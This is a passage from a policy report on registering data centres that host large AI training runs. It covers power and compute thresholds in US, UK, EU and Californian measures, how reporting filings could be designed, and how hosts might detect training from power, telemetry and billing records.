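| UK bill, 10 MW (enterprise) | 7,100 | 10 | 410 |
| US Senate bill, 50 MW | 24,000–30,000 | 33–42 | 98–123 |
| US 2023 order, sparse 8-bit | 25,300 | 35 | 116 |
| US 2023 order, dense 16-bit | 101,000 | 141 | 29 |

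A host at the EU threshold would need 22 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold may still suit energy statistics, but a law on AI training that copied it would cover a great many irrelevant businesses. The US export threshold is similarly low because the government wants to stop Chinese companies from renting any useful amount of compute, even if it is far less than a frontier run needs.

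The example site is close to the 50-megawatt threshold: its 29,000 H100s draw 49 megawatts with very efficient cooling, but more than 50 with ordinary cooling. It would be odd for a host's duty to register to depend on how efficient its cooling is, which is a good reason to count IT power alone. The same run on Blackwell chips would draw at most about 35 megawatts including cooling, so the host would not have to register.

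Some American measures set the threshold higher still. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* defines a data centre project as one with more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI. The House of Representatives used the same number in a bill on the cost of grid upgrades, which it passed 417 to 3 in September. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), Senate Democrats then blocked it. A site just under 100 megawatts could hold 48,000 to 60,000 H100s and finish the run in about two months, so a register with that threshold would miss sites that matter. Neither the 50-megawatt bill nor the 100-megawatt one had become law by the end of November, and both lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

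An AI register should also avoid the UK's higher threshold for enterprise sites and apply one threshold to them and to cloud providers. The higher threshold makes sense in rules meant to limit outages, because a company that runs a data centre only for itself mostly harms itself when the power fails. In an AI register, it could let a developer keep thousands of H100s in its own building without registering, while a cloud provider with a tenth as many would have to register.

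### Naming the number format

The two rows for the 2023 order differ by a factor of four only because they count operations differently. A chip can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and an H100 does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" speed, which is twice the "dense" speed because the chip can skip zeros when they make up half the numbers in each small group. Developers seldom benefit from the sparse speed in training.

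In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the example site has a theoretical maximum of about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, less than a third of the 2023 line. In sparse 8-bit arithmetic, the same chips reach 1.15 × 10²⁰ and exceed the line. The order referred to "integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI". The reference to integers and the phrase "theoretical maximum" suggest counting the fastest format on the data sheet, but "for training AI" is an argument against counting sparse speeds. A host's lawyer could have defended either reading, and newer chips with 4-bit formats would have widened the gap between the two figures.

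A statute can avoid ambiguity about chip speed by specifying dense 16-bit arithmetic or by using total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For an H100 that is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. In 8-bit arithmetic the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP is the same. This value is consistent with Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The same calculation explains the figure of about 750 H100s that The Vanguard USA (2026) repeats from TechCrunch for the November rule.

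The number format still affects the calculation under TPP. A developer who trains in 8-bit numbers may get nearly twice as many operations from the same TPP, and so could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in little more than half the days in the table. The 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 order had the same gap because it counted 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally.

### Runs spread over several hosts

If a developer rented 10,000 H100s from each of three hosts and connected the sites for one run, the 30,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 97 days, compared with 292 days at a single host. Each site would have 14 megawatts of IT power and draw perhaps 17 to 21 megawatts in total.

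The 2023 order would have covered none of these hosts, whatever the number format, because it counted only machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter". Until the Secretary of Commerce set other criteria, cloud providers were to report a foreign customer's run only if it exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP and took place on a cluster above the 10²⁰ threshold in one data centre. This run would have met the first condition but not the second, so providers would not have had to report it.

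The Senate bill combines facilities on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites". The three sites together draw 50 to 63 megawatts, so they would count if a fibre link is a connection, which the bill does not specify. The bill also requires whoever "operates" the data centre to report, and it is hard to tell who operates a group with three owners. Another bill in the U.S. Congress measures peak demand "in the aggregate", also with a 50-megawatt threshold. The UK bill treats a group of structures as one data centre without defining how close together they must be.

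The November export rule deals with this more directly. According to Morrison Foerster, its threshold applies at one data centre or across "linked data centers", which are sites whose connections, even if only digital, let them share resources, balance workloads and keep copies of the same data, so that they function as one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives almost the same list but joins it with "or" instead of "and". If sites must do all three, a developer training one model across three sites might avoid the clause, because the sites share resources but may not balance workloads in the way a cloud service does. If any one is enough, two sites that only keep backups for each other might count as linked. A register should use a simpler test and treat sites as linked if they can work on the same job.

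Such a clause works best against a company that owns all the sites. Such a company can't stay off the register by building three small data centres instead of a large one, and it has the information it needs to add them up. Companies will still try to arrange their business around the rule. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest.

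With three unrelated hosts, the clause gives the right total, but perhaps none of the hosts knows it. Each knows about its own 10,000 chips. It may notice that the customer has ordered a very fast connection to another site, but not know what is at the other end. Only the developer knows about all 30,000. The law could therefore require a customer that links sites to tell each host the combined capacity, and require the host to ask. An honest developer could comply easily, but if a developer lied to all three hosts, only the regulator could discover the total, by comparing what the hosts know.

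The regulator can add up the three hosts' capacity only if all three are already on its list. The most reliable way to ensure this is to set the registration threshold well below the capacity that causes concern. If the threshold were 10 megawatts of IT power, each of the three hosts would have to register. To stay below it, the developer would have to spread the H100s over at least five sites, each needing a separate contract and adding more slow links. Avoiding registration would be easier with Blackwell chips, which would need only three sites.

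### Keeping the threshold up to date

A threshold in megawatts gets weaker as chips and algorithms improve. The example run needed 41 megawatts on H100s and 23 on Blackwell chips. If better algorithms then halved the FLOP needed for an equally capable model, 12 megawatts would be enough. To keep covering models of the same capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold repeatedly. Meanwhile, developers keep building larger sites, and hosts will argue that the threshold should rise because it once covered only frontier sites and now covers ordinary businesses.

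A threshold set in TPP represents the same amount of computing power even as chips get faster. For example, 100,000,000 TPP is about 6,300 H100s drawing 9 megawatts, or 2,500 Blackwell chips drawing 5 megawatts. Either cluster would take about 460 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. But TPP does not account for better algorithms, and a landlord may not know what chips its tenant has installed. A sensible rule would use both power and TPP. A site would have to register if it houses accelerators and has at least 10 megawatts of IT power, or if whoever controls its chips knows that together they exceed 100,000,000 TPP.

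This would produce a manageable list. In 2023, Egan and Heim cited an estimate with an upper end of about 1,300 data centres of that size worldwide, most of them without AI chips. The number must have grown since, but one country's share is still likely to be in the hundreds at most. The number of companies would be smaller. In the UK, ten operators control two thirds of live data-centre capacity, according to the government's policy paper.

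Someone must be able to change the threshold once it is set. The Senate bill writes its 50-megawatt threshold into the statute, so only Congress could revise it. The 2023 order was more flexible. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, and it set interim figures so that reporting could begin before the Secretary had defined them. But this arrangement depended on a presidential order and ended with it. The UK government also says it can adjust the scope of its data-centre rules as technology, the market and the risks change.

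A legislature can combine the two by putting the duty to register and the first thresholds in the statute, and letting the regulator change the thresholds by regulation after a yearly review. Lowering a threshold creates new duties, so businesses need notice and a chance to object. The November export rule took effect on the day it was published, with comments open until 19 January 2027, and gave data centres already serving restricted companies 90 days to obtain a licence. Such speed may be necessary when chips could leave the country in the meantime. For a register, the regulator can consult first, because a data centre is unlikely to relocate to avoid entering its name and capacity.

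## What hosts would report and when

A regulator would need four separate filings, although proposals for compute reporting often describe a single report, because the facts go out of date at different speeds and different people know them. A site's address may not change for twenty years, but its number of chips can double within months, and a training run can begin and end in eight weeks. The table shows one workable way to divide the information among the filings.

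| Filing | Main fields | Due | Who signs | What triggers an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility entry | Operator, owner, address for legal papers, location, available IT power, whether the site houses accelerators | 30 days before the first accelerators start up | A director of the site's operator | A new owner or operator, or a change in available power |
| Capacity return | Number and model of accelerators, total TPP, peak IT load in each month, links to other sites | Every six months | Whoever controls the chips; the operator signs for the power figures | Installed TPP rises by a quarter |
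| Advance notice of a large run | Developer, sites, number of chips, planned FLOP, start and end dates | 30 days before the run starts | The developer | Planned FLOP rises by a quarter, the developer adds a site, or the run ends |
| Customer record | Customer's identity and owners, contract, capacity rented, dates of use, bills | Kept from signing; produced within 30 days of a demand | An officer of the host, who certifies the copy | A change in the customer's ownership or contract |

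The address for legal papers is probably the most useful field in the facility entry, because a regulator needs it to send the host a binding demand. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, point out that company registration makes a business answerable partly because it identifies someone authorised to accept a lawsuit.

The facility entry also needs an early deadline. The UK bill described in the previous section would give operators three months to notify Ofcom, the communications regulator. This is reasonable for a law about outages, but 50,000 H100s can finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in eight weeks, before the entry would be due.

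Filing the capacity return every six months is a compromise. When the US government proposed quarterly reports, trade associations asked for half-yearly or annual ones. McKernon and colleagues also propose two updates a year for their register of AI models, and would let a developer confirm that nothing had changed. The extra trigger covers a host that installs a large new cluster soon after filing.

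The developer has to give advance notice, because the host does not know how many FLOP its customer plans to use. The host can confirm only that the customer has reserved the capacity and for which dates. The customer record stays with the host until the regulator has a reason to ask for it.

### The US attempt

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from two groups. Developers of powerful models were to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster was to report its existence, location and total computing power.

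The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Section 705 lets the President require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs such studies, sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. It went to companies the bureau had identified as developing large models or planning to, so a host that only rented out machines may not have received it.

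Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* explains that under the existing survey regulations, nobody had to respond until the Bureau sent a survey. This is a poor way to find companies the government has not heard of. The rule the Bureau proposed in September 2024 would have required companies to report without waiting for a survey.

A company would email the Bureau by the 15th of January, April, July and October if it was carrying out a training run above the threshold or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fill in anything missing from its answers and seven days to clarify anything unclear. A company that had reported an activity and had nothing more to report would still have to confirm this for seven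 quarters in a row.

The fixed filing dates allowed a developer to start and finish a large training run before reporting it. Suppose a developer filed on 15 April, decided on 20 April to train a model on 50,000 H100s, started on 1 May and finished on 26 June. The run would first appear in the filing due on 15 July, nearly three weeks after it ended. Most developers plan large runs more than 11 days ahead, so the fixed dates would mainly have helped a developer who wanted to delay reporting. Setting the deadline a given time before the run starts avoids the problem.

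The draft also contained little about clusters. It improved the order's definition by excluding "sparse" speeds and dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. But the topics it required the Bureau's questions to cover were all about models: training activities, control of the finished model, safety tests and other safety information. The list left out a cluster's location and computing power, which the order had expressly required. The Bureau could still have asked about them, since the list was not exhaustive. But the draft did not expressly require a developer to name the cluster it had used, or a cluster's owner to name its customers, so the government might have received reports from both with no reliable way to match them.

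Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. The paper proposes that developers report which hardware they used, data centres report the type and number of their chips, and chipmakers report large sales. The Bureau could then compare the three sets of reports on the same hardware.

Industry mostly wanted to report less. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the frequency and said that a report would need input from many teams, including those that forecast customers' demand for compute. The burden of forecasting falls mainly on hosts, because a cloud provider has to guess what its customers will want in six months. The Chamber also asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. In its explanatory notes, the Bureau said that it did, but that a short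 confirmation was enough if nothing had changed. However, the text of the rule referred to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which sounds like a one-time event. A register entry for each facility, with a duty to update it, would have avoided the confusion.

SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, warned that the volume of data might overwhelm the Bureau. SIIA and CCIA both wanted one agreed method of counting compute and recommended the principles published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This is a good suggestion, since two honest companies could otherwise report different totals for identical runs. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected that compute thresholds might miss capable models and burden open-source projects.

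The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, called the rule an abuse of the Defense Production Act. The Bureau had argued that defence manufacturers would depend on large AI models, so the government needed to know which companies could build them and whether the models were safe and reliable. LawAI notes that Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security and critical infrastructure. Counting computing clusters seems a fairly ordinary use of a power to study industrial capacity. It is harder to justify using that power to demand, every quarter and indefinitely, the results of tests for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

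No court had to decide, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Bureau of Industry and Security had issued a final rule. By then the government had run one survey and proposed one rule, which a tracker of federal rules still listed as a proposal in February 2026. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the information but left section 705 unchanged. A later president could therefore order another survey, but only while Congress keeps renewing the Act, so a lasting register needs its own statute.

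### Registers for other purposes

Several governments have adopted or proposed reporting by data centres for reasons unrelated to AI training, mostly to monitor electricity use, water use and outages. The table shows the status of these measures in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it records | Would it reveal a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | In force | Energy, water and other operating data, yearly | No |
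| UK duty to notify Ofcom | Bill | Operator's name, address, contacts and representatives | No |
| California's AB 1577 | Signed September 2026 | Site details at start-up; power and energy by month, filed yearly | Not directly; it gives an upper limit |
| Beyer–Barragán and Markey bills | Introduced June 2026 | Environmental impacts of AI data centres, yearly | No |
| Warner's data-centre bill, S.5054 | Introduced July 2026 | Electricity, water, backup power and land use | No |
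| Warner's model bill, S.5061 | Introduced July 2026 | Frontier models, before release | Only if the developer releases the model |
| UK Data Centre Covenant | Government policy since October 2026 | Energy and water yearly; other information shared with government | Possibly |

California's law is the closest to a register of hosts. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1577* (2026) requires the operator of a data centre of at least 10 megawatts to send the California Energy Commission an entry when the site first receives power, and to correct it after any substantive change. The entry covers the site's name and addresses, the operator, the month it began operating, its floor area, its expected peak power and its on-site generation. At least once a year, the operator must also report monthly figures for the site's maximum load, installed IT capacity, total energy use and power usage effectiveness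 (PUE), which is total energy use divided by the IT equipment's energy use. Other fields cover refrigerants, fuel and batteries.

The bill was much broader when it was introduced in January, and followed the EU's reporting standards, according to GovTech's *Lawmakers Renew Push to Track Data Center Impacts*. DLA Piper (2026) described a version that would have covered sites from 500 kilowatts and required monthly filings. The legislature raised the threshold twentyfold, made the filings annual and removed the fields on water use, which other bills in the package cover. Most of the package takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

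These returns would not identify a training run, because they do not name customers and a site answering users' requests can use as much energy in a month as one training a model. But the energy figures set an upper limit on what a site could have trained. The commission can divide total energy by PUE to find how much the computers used. The previous section's example run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 98 gigawatt-hours on H100s, or about 55 on Blackwell chips. If a site's computers used only 30 gigawatt-hours in a year, it almost certainly did not host the whole of such a run. If they used 300, the commission would learn very little about whether it did. The commission would also get this information late, since a run in January might not appear in a return until the following year.

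The UK's list of fields is much shorter. According to the government's *Data centres* paper, operators would give their name, address, contact details, nominated representatives and anything else needed for serving documents, and would report significant changes. The list omits capacity, even though capacity determines who has to notify. Ofcom would know that a site was above 1 megawatt, but would have to ask whether it was closer to 2 or 200. Operators would also report significant incidents, but these would not include a training run that goes smoothly, however large the model.

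Of the data-centre reporting proposals in the table, only the bills in the US Congress from Representatives Beyer and Barragán and from Senator Markey are aimed specifically at AI. They would require reports on the "full range of environmental impacts", and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports except for confidential commercial information. An annual report would at least confirm that a site above 50 megawatts housed AI equipment, but it would not have to separate training from serving customers. A 2024 Senate bill on the same subject proposed only a voluntary system with no size threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast.

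King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes two relevant bills in Senator Warner's package of July 2026. S.5054 would cover every data centre with a demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not it was used for AI. New sites would file estimates at least 180 days before opening, and existing ones would report every year. Two federal agencies would publish the results. S.5061 would create a public register of frontier models, which a provider would have to join before putting a model on the market. It would also give the National Security Agency access to each model 21 days before it went on the market.

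The two bills would not link any data centre to a model on the register, because the data-centre disclosures cover water, power and land but not customers. A developer would not have to register a model it trained for internal use. King & Spalding thinks the bills are unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends.

A compute register should copy one clause from S.5054, which would void confidentiality agreements that prevent a company from making the required disclosures. Without it, a host that has promised a tenant secrecy would have to break either its contract or the law.

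EU operators send their energy data to a common database, along with the volume of data entering and leaving the site. A low volume would be only weak evidence that a site is training a model rather than answering users, because text answers also contain very little data.

The UK Data Centre Covenant of 28 October 2026 is policy rather than law. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) explains that data centres the government considers "strategic" may get help obtaining grid power sooner if they pass five tests. The security test includes sharing information with the government and the National Cyber Security Centre. The description does not limit this to energy or outages, so officials could presumably ask about training runs. But the Covenant would produce at best a partial register, because a company that doesn't need the help has no reason to agree.

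A related proposal from Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, may prove more useful. Ofgem wants data centres of 10 megawatts or more that are waiting for a grid connection to show evidence of a credible end user, or of a plan to use the site themselves. If this goes ahead, Ofgem might learn the names of some tenants years before they install any chips.

### A sample entry

Suppose a colocation operator, Fenwick Data Halls, runs a site with 60 megawatts of IT power. The site has one tenant, Larkspur AI, which installs its own machines. The table combines the main fields from all four filings and shows who could truthfully complete each field.

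| Field | Sample entry | Filing | Who knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and address for legal papers | Fenwick Data Halls, 1 Mill Lane | Facility | Host |
| Location | Coldwater campus | Facility | Host |
| Available IT power | 60 MW | Facility | Host |
| Houses accelerators | Yes, from 1 March 2027 | Facility | Tenant; host sees deliveries |
| Peak IT load, May 2027 | 55 MW | Capacity | Host |
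| Accelerators installed | 40,000 H100s | Capacity | Tenant |
| Total TPP | 632,000,000 | Capacity | Tenant |
| Links to other sites | One fibre route to a second campus | Capacity | Host knows the cable, tenant the far end |
| Customer | Larkspur AI | Customer record | Host |
| Customer's main owners | Two founders, 30% each | Customer record | Tenant |
| Owner of the chips | Larkspur Leasing | Customer record | Tenant |
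| Planned run | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Advance notice | Tenant |
| Run dates | 1 June to 28 August 2027 | Advance notice | Tenant |
| FLOP used | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Advance notice, on completion | Tenant |

Fenwick can complete five of the fourteen rows from its own records. It can see part of the information for two more, and for the other seven it would have to copy whatever Larkspur told it. If Fenwick were a cloud provider that owned the machines, it would also know the chips, their owner and their total TPP, but it still would not know the planned FLOP.

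Each company should therefore sign only for the rows it knows, and the form should mark any answer that the host has merely passed on. If the reported number of chips turns out to be false, the regulator can then see which company made the claim. If the form required Fenwick's director to vouch for all fourteen rows, a cautious director would refuse to sign, and a less cautious one would sign without knowing whether the statements were true.

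The regulator can still use the host's few rows to check the tenant's. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the 40,000 H100s Larkspur declared would draw about 56 megawatts, which is consistent with the metered 55. If Larkspur had declared 20,000, those chips would account for only 28 megawatts, and the regulator would have good reason to ask what was using the rest.

However, the meter can't show which chips are in the racks. About 28,000 Blackwell chips would also draw 56 megawatts, but they have nearly 1.8 times the computing power of 40,000 H100s. A tenant could install the Blackwell chips, declare 40,000 H100s, and pass the check while hiding a large part of its capacity. Chaudhry's proposal that chipmakers report large sales would help, because the regulator could compare the declared chip model with what Nvidia had sold. Resold and leased chips would be harder to follow.

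None of the data-centre registers in the previous table expressly requires the operator to name its tenant. California's law makes the operator responsible for the whole site "regardless of the individual parties that may rent or host equipment", and it forbids the commission from disclosing a particular customer's energy use. That is sensible for energy planning, but the tenant's name is probably the most important item for finding large training runs.

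### A new register or extra fields

Adding fields to an existing register is convenient because the regulator already has the list, operators already have logins, and nobody has to submit the same address twice. GovTech's *Legislators Weigh New Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* reports that opponents of AB 1577 called it duplicative and a threat to smaller operators. The final law tells the commission to aim to reduce duplicate filings.

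The UK bill looks like the easiest place to add reporting fields, because ministers could add them by secondary legislation rather than a new act. Available IT power would be a natural addition, since the threshold already depends on it. Chip counts and training plans are more doubtful, because the bill is about keeping services secure and running, and the notification exists so that Ofcom can maintain its list of operators. A host could argue that the number of FLOP used to train a tenant's next model is irrelevant to both purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security faced a similar complaint when it tried to use an industrial survey power to collect the results of AI safety tests.

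Existing registers also leave out sites that matter for AI. AB 1577 exempts publicly funded research and national security facilities. The UK bill exempts the intelligence services' own data centres and those that handle secret government data. There may be good reasons to keep some of these off an AI register too, but a legislature should decide that separately rather than copy the exemptions from a law about electricity or outages.

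It would be better to split the filings between existing and new law. Where a country already has a register of data centres, the facility entry should go there, with a few added fields and a right for the AI regulator to receive a copy. A new statute should require the capacity return and the notice of a large run, state their purpose, and have hosts send them to officials who can interpret them. An energy commission could store a figure of 632,000,000 TPP but would have little reason to notice that it was wrong. The US has no federal register to extend, so all the filings there would need new legislation.

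### Public or confidential

A public register lets people outside government find its mistakes. Residents know when someone has built a large data centre nearby, and analysts who study satellite images can notice that a site is missing or that its stated power is implausible. California publishes only anonymised totals, so the public cannot tell from them whether a particular site has reported.

A register can publish each site's operator, town and approximate IT power. Doing so adds little to the security risk, which is the usual objection to publication, because outsiders can already find most of the largest sites. A government could withhold the occasional site whose location is sensitive. The number and model of the chips should stay confidential because that information is commercially valuable to competitors.

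Advance notices are the most sensitive filings. Unlike the customer record, they can't stay with the host, because the regulator needs them before the run begins. To limit the damage from a leak, the regulator can collect only the fields in the table, restrict access to a few named officials, and delete the building's identity and the dates once the run is over and any inquiry has closed, keeping only the developer's name and the final FLOP count.

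It should also not collect the notices by email, which the Bureau proposed doing in 2024. SIIA noted that companies often encrypt an attachment and then send the password in a second email, so anyone who gets into the inbox has both. It suggested an isolated system with strict access controls, possibly modelled on a portal that the US government already uses for software security declarations. To keep competitors from obtaining capacity returns and advance notices, the statute should also exempt them from freedom-of-information requests, as CCIA and the Chamber wanted for the 2024 reports.

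## What a host can observe of a customer's training run

In the previous section's example, the colocation operator could complete only five of the fourteen rows from its own records. But a host can often infer more about a customer than it could formally attest to, because training a large model takes an unusual amount of equipment and uses it in an unusual way. How much the host can infer depends on its position between the electricity supply and the customer's software.

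### What each host sees

**A landlord** can observe a training run through its electricity meter and cooling system, which give much the same information because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. During training, thousands of accelerators run at or near their rated power for days or months. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of power problems, this resembles a large, steady industrial load when measured hour by hour. Power also drops suddenly when many chips go idle together, falling within seconds towards 20 to 25 per cent of the site's full level. Power use for answering users' requests varies irregularly with demand.

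A landlord who bills on half-hourly readings would miss most of those drops. Even with better readings, power alone can't distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The run also has to be large relative to the site to stand out in the readings. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or 0.25 per cent of a 60-megawatt site.

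A colocation operator can also measure each rack's power use. Its staff receive the customer's deliveries, so they know roughly how many servers there are and usually the make. They install or approve the cables between halls and out of the building. Dense, fast cabling between racks suggests one large cluster rather than many separate machines. But the operator does not see the traffic on those cables unless it also runs the network.

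A bare-metal provider rents out whole machines, and the customer installs all the software. Because the provider owns the machines, it knows the exact model and number of chips and how they connect. It also knows the rental dates from the contract, so it can calculate the most computing the customer could have done. However, it usually has no software on the machines to measure how heavily the customer uses the chips.

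A cloud provider typically runs a layer of its own software beneath the customer's, so it sees much more. Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect billing details by account, power consumption and the traffic between machines. Some also record how busy each chip and its memory are. They interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and concluded that providers often use these records to understand customers' jobs and improve their services. If the customer is a reseller, the provider has the same technical records, but the account is in the reseller's name.

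Cloud providers' terms generally forbid reading a customer's code or data unless the provider has to do so to keep the cluster working or the law compels it. Heim and colleagues argue that a host can still infer two useful facts from the outside: whether the customer was training a model, and how much compute the customer used.

### Training or inference

Each training step runs a batch of data through the model (the forward pass), works out the corrections (the backward pass) and applies them (the optimiser update). Inference has only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found the optimiser update especially easy to recognise. They attribute this to memory speed limiting the chip during the update, which makes that phase quieter than the others.

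The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore needs about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). In a large run, the chips also exchange results at every step, which creates a regular pattern in the network traffic and power draw.

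Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider could use such differences as follows:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations on which someone could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. Few customers rent these, so it can ignore nearly everyone else.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each configuration and records the power, traffic and utilisation.
3. It uses the recordings to set simple thresholds, or to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort jobs into categories.
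4. When a customer rents one of the listed configurations, the provider verifies its identity, asks what the job is, and compares the answer with the classifier's result. If the result is uncertain, staff investigate further.

Researchers writing in 2024 expected large-scale training to involve tens of thousands of accelerators working at a fairly constant rate, with regular communication between them and little traffic to or from the internet. A service for the public would have more internet traffic, and its load would rise and fall with demand.

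The provider can do most of the screening in the first step, by checking how many chips the customer has. Fifty chips are too few to train a frontier model, whatever the traffic looks like, but if a customer has 50,000, the provider has good reason to ask what it is running even before using a classifier.

### The amount of compute

A host can use its billing records to calculate an upper limit on the compute in a customer's training run. Suppose a cloud provider charges a customer for 20,000 H100s for 60 days, which comes to 28.8 million chip-hours. At its dense 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, an H100 does about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. Multiplying the two gives 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most that a training run in that number format could have used on those chips in that time.

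The real figure is lower, because no customer keeps its chips at peak speed for two months. But the provider may not know the utilisation, or whether the customer trained with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The table shows the effect of both.

| Utilisation | FLOP in 16-bit | FLOP in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (upper bound) | 1.03 × 10²⁶ | 2.05 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.03 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.2 × 10²⁵ |
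| 30% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |

If utilisation was between 30 and 50 per cent, the customer used between 3.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a more than threefold range. The whole range is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so a customer who claims to have stayed below it must have left the chips mostly idle or spent most of the capacity on something else. California's threshold of 10²⁶ is just below the top of the range, so the host can't tell from the bill whether the customer crossed it.

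The calculation is also easy to get wrong. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. But at that utilisation of the H100's dense 16-bit peak, 60,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and 38,000 would be enough. A provider that examined only customers with 60,000 or more chips would therefore miss some who could cross the threshold.

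A cloud provider can narrow the range by measuring. Accelerators have counters for the instructions they execute and the data they move, and Heim and colleagues think these could give a very accurate total. But a chip's standard utilisation reading shows how much of the time it was busy, not how close it came to its peak speed. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports that utilisation in training often approaches 80 per cent, twice the figure assumed in this report's examples. The difference may well arise because the paper's figure measures busy time and this report's measures the share of peak speed. A provider that put 80 per cent into the formula would double its estimate.

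Power consumption is a poorer substitute for a count of operations. A busy machine draws far more power than an idle one, but its consumption does not rise in proportion to the operations it performs. To estimate operations from power, a host would have to measure how the two relate on each type of machine.

Even an exact total of compute includes everything the customer did with the chips, including repeated calculations and trial runs. To attribute compute to one model, the provider also has to classify the workload, so the accuracy of the estimate for a particular run depends on that classification. If the provider classified 45 of the 60 days as a single training job, the estimate at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit would fall from 4.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

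### How well classification works

When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, the best evidence came from classifiers trained on chip-level records of more than 3,000 jobs from the MIT Supercloud. The classifiers distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues were cautious about this result because researchers had run most of the labelled jobs in such studies themselves, on few kinds of hardware. They also thought a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

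Rahman and Tajdari ran the test that comes closest to what a cloud provider could do now. Once a second, they collected nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Their 1,404 runs covered training, inference and other work such as video rendering, on nine chip models ranging from a laptop card to the B200. Their classifier used these readings to identify training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It was more than 99 per cent accurate on undisguised jobs run on a chip model it had not been trained on.

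The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the work that was not training. If this rate applied to every half-minute of recording, a single chip that answered users' requests all day would set off nearly 90 false alarms. A provider would therefore have to look for flags that persist for hours across many chips, as they would in a real training run. It could also raise the classifier's threshold, but would then miss more training.

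A colocation operator can't easily copy this method, because its tenant controls the software that supplies the readings and could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and sampling the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models absent from its training data.

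*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took a different approach with the same type of chip. Its detector learned what the declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and flagged anything that didn't match. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If 20,000 chips each had a probe and the same rate held, there would be about 55,000 false alarms a day. The method also depends on complete and honest recordings of the declared work. If the operator tampers with them, the detector can miss training without any sign that it is failing.

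Both probe studies used one chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, so neither shows whether a host could do something similar for a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines that question with a simulation. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then communicate together, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. The exact rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the paper adapts a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy to track it.

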